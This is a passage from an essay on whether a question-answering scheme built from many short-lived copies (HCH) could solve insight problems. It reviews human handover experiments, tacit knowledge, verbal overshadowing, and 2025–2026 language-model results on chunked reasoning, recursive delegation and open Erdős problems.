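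Ought's researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions because they hadn't rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. They thought the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might improve with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said they hadn't learned much from it about factored cognition in general, because the failures could have come from the problems, the people or the software. The players also had different habits. Copies of one programmer would find each other's code easier to read, though they would tend to overlook the same mistakes.

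The relay is still fairly good evidence against ten-minute episodes for problems of this size, since reading alone could use up a whole turn. It is much weaker evidence against day-long episodes.

### Taking over a tool, a film or a method

A separate experiment did compare handing work over with other ways of organising the same amount of labour. Participants played a computer game in which they combined simple resources into tools, and then those tools into better ones. To make an axe, for example, they first had to make a handle, a sharpened rock and some string. Each team had 50 minutes of labour in total. Some people worked alone for 50 minutes, some pairs worked side by side for 25 minutes, and in other pairs one person worked for 25 minutes before the other took over for the remaining 25.

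The researcher expected the pairs who took turns to do best. These pairs made about 1.8 more inventions than people working alone and about 0.9 fewer than pairs working side by side, but neither difference was significant (p = .15 and p = .49). Handing over halfway therefore did no detectable harm, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People who took over were less likely to repeat their partner's wrong guesses than people who worked at the same time as their partner.

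In this game, the second player inherits finished tools, which work just as well for somebody who didn't make them. The researcher thought handing over work would be much less useful on an insight problem, because a failed attempt may leave the next thinker no closer to the answer than no attempt would. For example, a copy that has spent its episode trying to throw Zoe's stone into the sky has nothing as useful as an axe to pass on.

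Films are closer to the unfinished ideas that HCH would have to pass on. Stanford GSB's *Creativity May Suffer When Mature Projects Change Hands* describes research by Justin Berg and Alisa Yu on about 5,700 films released in the United States since 1915. They looked at who conceived, wrote and directed each film, and measured creativity by critics' ratings. Films tended to be less creative when the director had received a finished screenplay from somebody else, but not when the director had taken over somebody else's idea early enough to write the screenplay.

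Directors who get to film their own screenplays may be unusually talented or have unusual freedom, so the ratings alone can't show that the handover made the films worse. Berg and Yu therefore ran an experiment in which people developed an advertisement for soft pretzels made with cricket flour. Again, the results were less creative when people took over late. They had had no chance to shape the idea, and found it hard to feel that the project was theirs or to form a coherent vision of it.

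This suggests that a copy should pass on a rough idea, with permission to change it, instead of a detailed plan. But in Ought's relay, a detailed plan with small, separate steps helped most. A successor with ten minutes has no time to reshape an idea, so the two pieces of advice are compatible only if episodes are fairly long. Berg also warned that a sense of ownership can hurt early in a project, when people who feel protective of an idea explore less. A fresh copy might do better at that stage because it isn't yet attached to any idea.

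In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues studied longer chains of people. They asked each person to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five tries, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels became faster over five generations, but people's understanding of them did not improve. When asked to predict which of two wheels would be faster, later generations did no better than earlier ones.

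In other chains, participants could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked. This didn't make the wheels faster. Many of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors that mattered, and people who inherited a one-factor theory tended to experiment only with that factor. So an explanation can limit a successor in the same way as a remembered wrong answer, and may do so even when it is true.

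Bill Thompson and colleagues (2022) had 3,450 people sort a hidden sequence of numbers and pass their methods on through twelve generations. A few people discovered very good methods, including some that computer scientists already knew. Complex methods like these survived when later participants could choose whom to learn from. Otherwise, they often died out, and people used simpler methods that were easier to pass on but didn't work as well.

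HCH could reproduce the successful arrangement by producing many sets of notes and letting each successor choose the best. People in the sorting task could choose well because every method had a score, which an unfinished theory lacks. A copy that picks the clearest notes may pick the most conventional ones. Thompson's result is therefore encouraging for methods that copies can test as they go, but we can't learn much from it about ideas that look worse than their rivals until nearly complete.

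### What the laser builders couldn't read

The sociologist Harry Collins found an extreme case of lost knowledge in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to build a new kind of gas laser called the TEA laser. Scientists had published papers about the design, but Collins found no laboratory that had succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful laboratory had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, and contact with someone who had only read about one didn't help.

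People call knowledge of this kind tacit, but it can be tacit for different reasons. Collins described some laser builders who kept a certain wire short only because they were copying a laser that worked. They didn't know at the time that the wire had to be short, so they couldn't have put this in a paper. Other details are easy to state, but the writer leaves them out because they seem obvious or because the writer doesn't know what the reader is missing.

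These problems should affect HCH less than they affected the laser builders. Its copies don't have to handle equipment, and they all start with the same training, so a copy writing notes has a good idea of what the reader already knows. But after a day with a problem, the writer may no longer remember which step it found confusing that morning, and may leave out the sentence that its successor needs. HCH could check for this by giving the notes to a fresh copy, asking it to use the idea on a test problem, and revising the notes if that copy fails.

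Losses of this kind also occur in mathematics, where there is no equipment. William Thurston wrote in a 1994 essay that mathematicians in the same field can often explain an idea to each other in a few minutes, while a reader may need many hours to get it from a paper. In conversation they can draw, gesture and ask about points they don't understand. A relay player can't do this because its predecessor has already left. In the versions of HCH that allow follow-up questions to the same helper, a copy could save an hour of its episode to answer its successor's questions. If Thurston is right, that hour might be more useful than one spent improving the notes.

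### Whether writing an idea down harms it

Writing notes might damage an unfinished idea as well as leave part of it out. In 1993 Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks interrupted people who were working on insight problems and asked some of them to write down how they had been trying to solve the problem. The people who wrote went on to solve fewer problems than those who were given an unrelated task. In another experiment, thinking aloud interfered with solving insight problems but not ordinary ones. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. One explanation is that people concentrate on what they can put into words and lose track of the rest.

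Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. In 2010, Ken Gilhooly and colleagues compared people who solved problems silently with people who thought aloud. Thinking aloud did no more harm on insight problems than on other problems, but it did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones.

A study that finds no significant effect may simply have had too few participants. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, therefore reanalysed earlier studies with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of an effect means the data are six times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't, and one close to 1 means the data barely favour either hypothesis. Kiyokawa and Dienes concluded that some studies had been wrong to report no effect. Those studies therefore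 count less against the theory, but the reanalysis doesn't show that the effect is large or that it occurs on every kind of problem.

Even a large effect might not matter much for HCH if each copy writes its notes at the end. Schooler's participants had to return to the problem after describing their approach, whereas a copy that has finished has no more work to disrupt. It would still have to stop thinking early enough to write, and might miss an idea it was about to have. Workers who write notes every few minutes are more exposed to the effect, because they return to the problem each time.

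The successor may be at greater risk than the writer. If people find it easiest to describe the approaches they tried deliberately, their notes will mostly contain those, which are likely to be the wrong ones for a problem that needs restructuring. A copy could partly avoid this by leaving its rough diagrams and half-worked examples as they are, without a summary. Gilhooly's result suggests doing this especially for spatial problems, where a drawing may also be quicker to understand than a written explanation.

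## Language models that reason in short episodes

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the model's context, the text it can read at that moment. Its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Every run with an empty context therefore starts from the same state, with no memory of other runs, whereas a person such as Poincaré could not return to an earlier state and start again. An experimenter can give the same model one long run, or divide the work among many short runs that share only written notes, and compare the results.

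### Clearing the page

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and normally all of that reasoning stays in its context. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes a training method called Delethink, which makes the model work in chunks of a fixed size, for example 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. After each chunk, the software clears the context and restarts the model with only a short carryover, such as the end of that chunk. This is much like Ought's relay of programmers, except that the model gradually learns to write useful carryovers because training rewards it for correct final answers.

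Milad Aghajohari and colleagues, who developed the method, trained a small model to reason in such chunks for up to 24,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, it did at least as well as the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens in one stretch. Contest problems sometimes require a change of representation, but they rely on known techniques, and good students can solve them in an afternoon.

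Short chunks also require less computation. The computation needed to relate every token to every earlier one grows with the square of the length, so a stretch of 96,000 tokens takes 144 times as much as one of 8,000, while twelve separate chunks of 8,000 take only 12 times as much, ignoring the carryovers. Because computation costs money, AI companies have a commercial reason to find out how well short episodes work, whatever they think of HCH.

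Delethink passes on the end of the old text unchanged. In *InftyThink+* (2026), the model instead writes a summary after each round of reasoning. A summary can cover the whole round, but it may leave out an odd detail that matters later.

### A million moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used much shorter episodes. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the model chose one move per call.

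A model that is right 99% of the time would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. MAKER therefore asks several copies for each move and continues until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the votes are independent and all the wrong ones agree, the right move wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives the system about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives it about a 99% chance.

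Each call came with a known rule for choosing the next move, so the model didn't have to discover anything. MAKER shows that very short episodes can reliably carry out an enormous procedure once somebody has written it down. Voting would do harm on a riddle like the one about Zoe's stone. If 40% of copies have the right idea, that idea wins a four-vote lead only 16% of the time, and if 1% have it, it practically never wins. HCH needs to check unusual answers on their merits instead of counting how many copies gave them.

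### Copies that call copies

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way for a model to work on a text that may be too long for its context. The software keeps the text outside the model, which can write small programs to search it, cut it up and give pieces to fresh copies of itself. The method works on inputs more than ten times as long as the context. With GPT-5, it scored a median of 26% higher across four kinds of task than compaction, in which the model summarizes its context when it runs out of room. A summary loses details permanently, whereas these copies can always go back to the original text. Ought's idea of passing references to unread data seems good.

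However, the copies in that experiment usually couldn't delegate further. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated it with two other models and allowed deeper recursion. With deeper recursion, the models made redundant calls, took far longer and sometimes stopped following the required format. HCH has no limit on depth, so it depends on each copy stopping delegation at the right point and answering the question itself. These models were poor at this, though people or better-trained models might manage it.

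*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to the ideal HCH. When a copy of the model writes a sub-question, the software pauses it and gives the question to a fresh copy, which can write sub-questions of its own. The software then adds the answer to the first copy's text and resumes that copy. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares this arrangement with an ordinary chain of thought, where the model can still read all its earlier work. A recursive copy can read only its own text and the answers it has received, so it would miss an observation like Harth's footnote unless another copy included it in an answer.

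The long-text tasks mostly require finding and combining information, which takes many steps but no new concept. To learn whether models can find new ideas, we have to look at problems that nobody had solved.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). He chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each problem. For each attempt, a model had up to $300 of computation and 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof that Lean would accept.

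A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the number of problems solved to five. The table includes every completed attempt at those five problems.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Working time of each success | Cost of each success |
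|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 hours | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 hours | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, two to five at each, and all failed. So attempts by copies of one mind tend to succeed or fail together. But the copies didn't always use the same argument. Bloom's preliminary judgment is that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three different arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contain three.

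The six successes on problem 74 took 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours, which gives a rough idea of whether restarting would have helped. The mean was 10.8 hours and the standard deviation was 5.5. They would be about equal if the hazard rate, the chance of success per hour for a run that has not yet succeeded, had been constant. A standard deviation of about half the mean suggests that the hazard rate rose as Astra worked, with *k* around 2 in the earlier formula, which favours long runs over restarts.

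Six run times are a very small sample, and much of each run may have gone into writing the proof in Lean, which can be a huge job. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean. So Astra may have had the idea for problem 74 within the first hour.

In these runs, too, Astra had more than long thinking time, because it could delegate work to subagents and keep notes in a persistent memory. On an earlier set of open conjectures, such tools made no difference to accuracy.

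Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Astra had failed on most of them in about three attempts each, but a different model, possibly with far more computation, solved several within two months. So for HCH, choosing a better H may matter more than adding copies of it.

### Where the ideas came from

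Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is about graphs, sets of points with edges joining some of them. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, if *n* is at least *k*.

Astra's proof uses orderings of the graph's points rather than trying to fit the tree into the graph piece by piece, which is an obvious approach. For each ordering, it counts the points that share an edge with the first one. If the graph has *n* points and *m* edges, these counts add up to 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. Astra proved by induction that if some tree with *k* points is missing from the graph, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. So *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2, and any graph with more edges must contain the tree.

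This looks like restructuring, since the solver stops trying to place a tree and starts counting lists. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Once someone has found it, another mathematician can learn the main idea in minutes, so HCH could easily pass the insight on.

We know more about how an idea arose in an earlier case. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a cleverly scaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős believed no arrangement could do much better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI said the model was general-purpose and had no special system for searching through proofs.

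Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, discuss the result in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system, the numbers *a* + *bi* with whole *a* and *b*, and he got more pairs by using more and more primes. A natural next step would be to try another number system, but Will Sawin explains that any single system gives essentially the same bound, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. At one point in its reasoning, it described their enormous degree (a measure of this complexity) as "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

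Arul Shankar, who studied the reasoning, says that the model spent most of it trying to disprove the conjecture. The model went through many ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, and then worked out the proof methodically. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of increasing the degree, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He may have lacked the willingness to pursue an unpromising idea, which HCH could supply by assigning copies to such ideas. However, the record is incomplete, since Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the reasoning, not the original output.

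Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard such a proof is to find by considering the shortest series of hints that would let an expert work out the rest. If the hints contain *k* bits of information and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because without hints the expert could try all 2^*k* possibilities. His first two hints for this problem are to look for a counterexample and to generalize the best known construction. The third, which he got from Sawin, is to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded.

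This measure fits HCH well. If the hints amount to 20 bits, about a million copies could cover every possible series of hints by trying one each. At 100 bits, it would take the 2¹⁰⁰ copies in Shah's example. The copy with the right hints must also finish within its episode or pass on its partial work. Gowers guesses that this proof needs fairly few hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem would have needed many more.

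A person directed the work behind the most famous result. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it the next day, though no human fully understands it yet.

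Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* reports that the work took about six weeks, with Alpöge guiding it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, but Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. If so, one person came up with the approach and kept track of the project for weeks, while the model did technical work that he admits was beyond his expertise. This is better evidence for combining a human with a model than for replacing long immersion with short episodes.

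OpenAI's claimed solution to a fluid flow problem looks more like HCH, since OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, says OpenAI took the same approach they did. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. While people disagree about where the approach came from, we can't tell from the result whether the agents would have found it alone.

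### Daydreams and saxophones

In 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen asked, in *LLM Daydreaming*, why language models had yet to produce a genuine breakthrough. He suggested that this was because their parameters are frozen, so they can't learn from experience, and because they have nothing like the background activity of a resting human brain, which he considers a source of spontaneous insight. He gave the idea for the essay as an example of such insight, since it came to him while he was writing about the aesthetics of video games.

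Branwen proposed a "day-dreaming loop". One model would keep drawing pairs of concepts from memory and looking for connections, and another would pick out the valuable connections, which would go back into memory for use in further pairs. Most pairs would yield nothing useful, and he called the effort spent on them a "daydreaming tax". HCH could run such a loop in short episodes. With 10,000 concepts there are about 50 million pairs, far fewer than the episodes in the ten-level tree. So if the loop worked, it would show that HCH doesn't need a wandering mind.

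The results of 2026 have made his premise out of date. The model behind the unit-distance result seems to have needed neither a daydreaming loop nor a break. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes Gowers as saying that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had worked on for a considerable time. He presumably took breaks during that time, including sleep, and the model took none.

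Branwen's argument is still plausible for finding questions. People had already posed the unit-distance problem, the Riemann hypothesis and the problems in Bloom's list, whereas Branwen's own idea answered a question nobody had asked him. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Daniel Litt, who finds it harder in his own research to discover the right lemmas than to prove them. HCH gets its main question from outside, but its copies have to think of the sub-questions.

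Patel (2025), a podcast host, objected on different grounds in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, arguing that language models can't build up skill and context at work over months as an employee does. Patel compared this to learning the saxophone, which a child does by playing, listening and adjusting. If each student instead got one try and then left written advice for the next, who had never touched the instrument, no student would learn to play, however good the notes became.

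His students are like copies in a chain. But playing the saxophone is a physical skill, about the hardest kind of knowledge to write down, while a proof is already a text. HCH could also start with an H who plays well. The comparison fits better when a copy has to develop a feel for an unfamiliar subject. None of the 2026 results refutes Patel on that point, because the models got their feel for mathematics in training and Alpöge could remember what had happened in earlier weeks.

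### What a model brings to each run

A language model starts every run with more knowledge than any human H could have. The unit-distance proof uses tools that number theorists had already published but few geometers knew. Bloom thinks people missed it partly because finding it required both knowing those tools and spending serious time trying to disprove the conjecture. Melanie Wood believes that the right group of experts could have found the counterexample if they had looked for one. The result is good evidence that a well-read mind can make new connections without years of immersion in a problem. It is weaker evidence about questions for which nobody has yet developed the tools, and moral philosophy may contain many such questions.

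Because these models are trained on so much text, it is also hard to tell a new idea from a remembered one. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions in existing papers. Bloom's 68 problems had no published solutions, which rules out simple copying, but a proof can still be a small variation on something in the literature.

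Models also don't get tired, sleep or go for walks, so their successes can't show whether a break would help a person. A wrong idea stays in a model's context word for word until the software removes it, whereas a human memory fades. Clearing the context is the nearest equivalent to forgetting, but a method like Delethink can carry the wrong idea into the next chunk.

Time isn't comparable either. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, it produces 2.7 million in 15 hours, or about 340 of Delethink's chunks. That is a very long episode by human standards. Astra's successes on open problems all took at least five hours. Delethink and MAKER show that short episodes can be enough for contest problems and known procedures. The open-problem results, however, come from long runs or from runs that combine long work with notes and helpers.

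The missing experiment would give one model the same open problem and the same total number of tokens, sometimes in one long run and sometimes in short chunks with a carryover. Problem 548 would be suitable because Astra solved it in only one of three attempts, so either method could do better. The model would need to have been trained before the solution appeared. If long runs succeed a third of the time and short chunks halve that rate, researchers would need about 100 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $363 a run, this would cost about $73,000, a third of what all the attempts with Astra cost.
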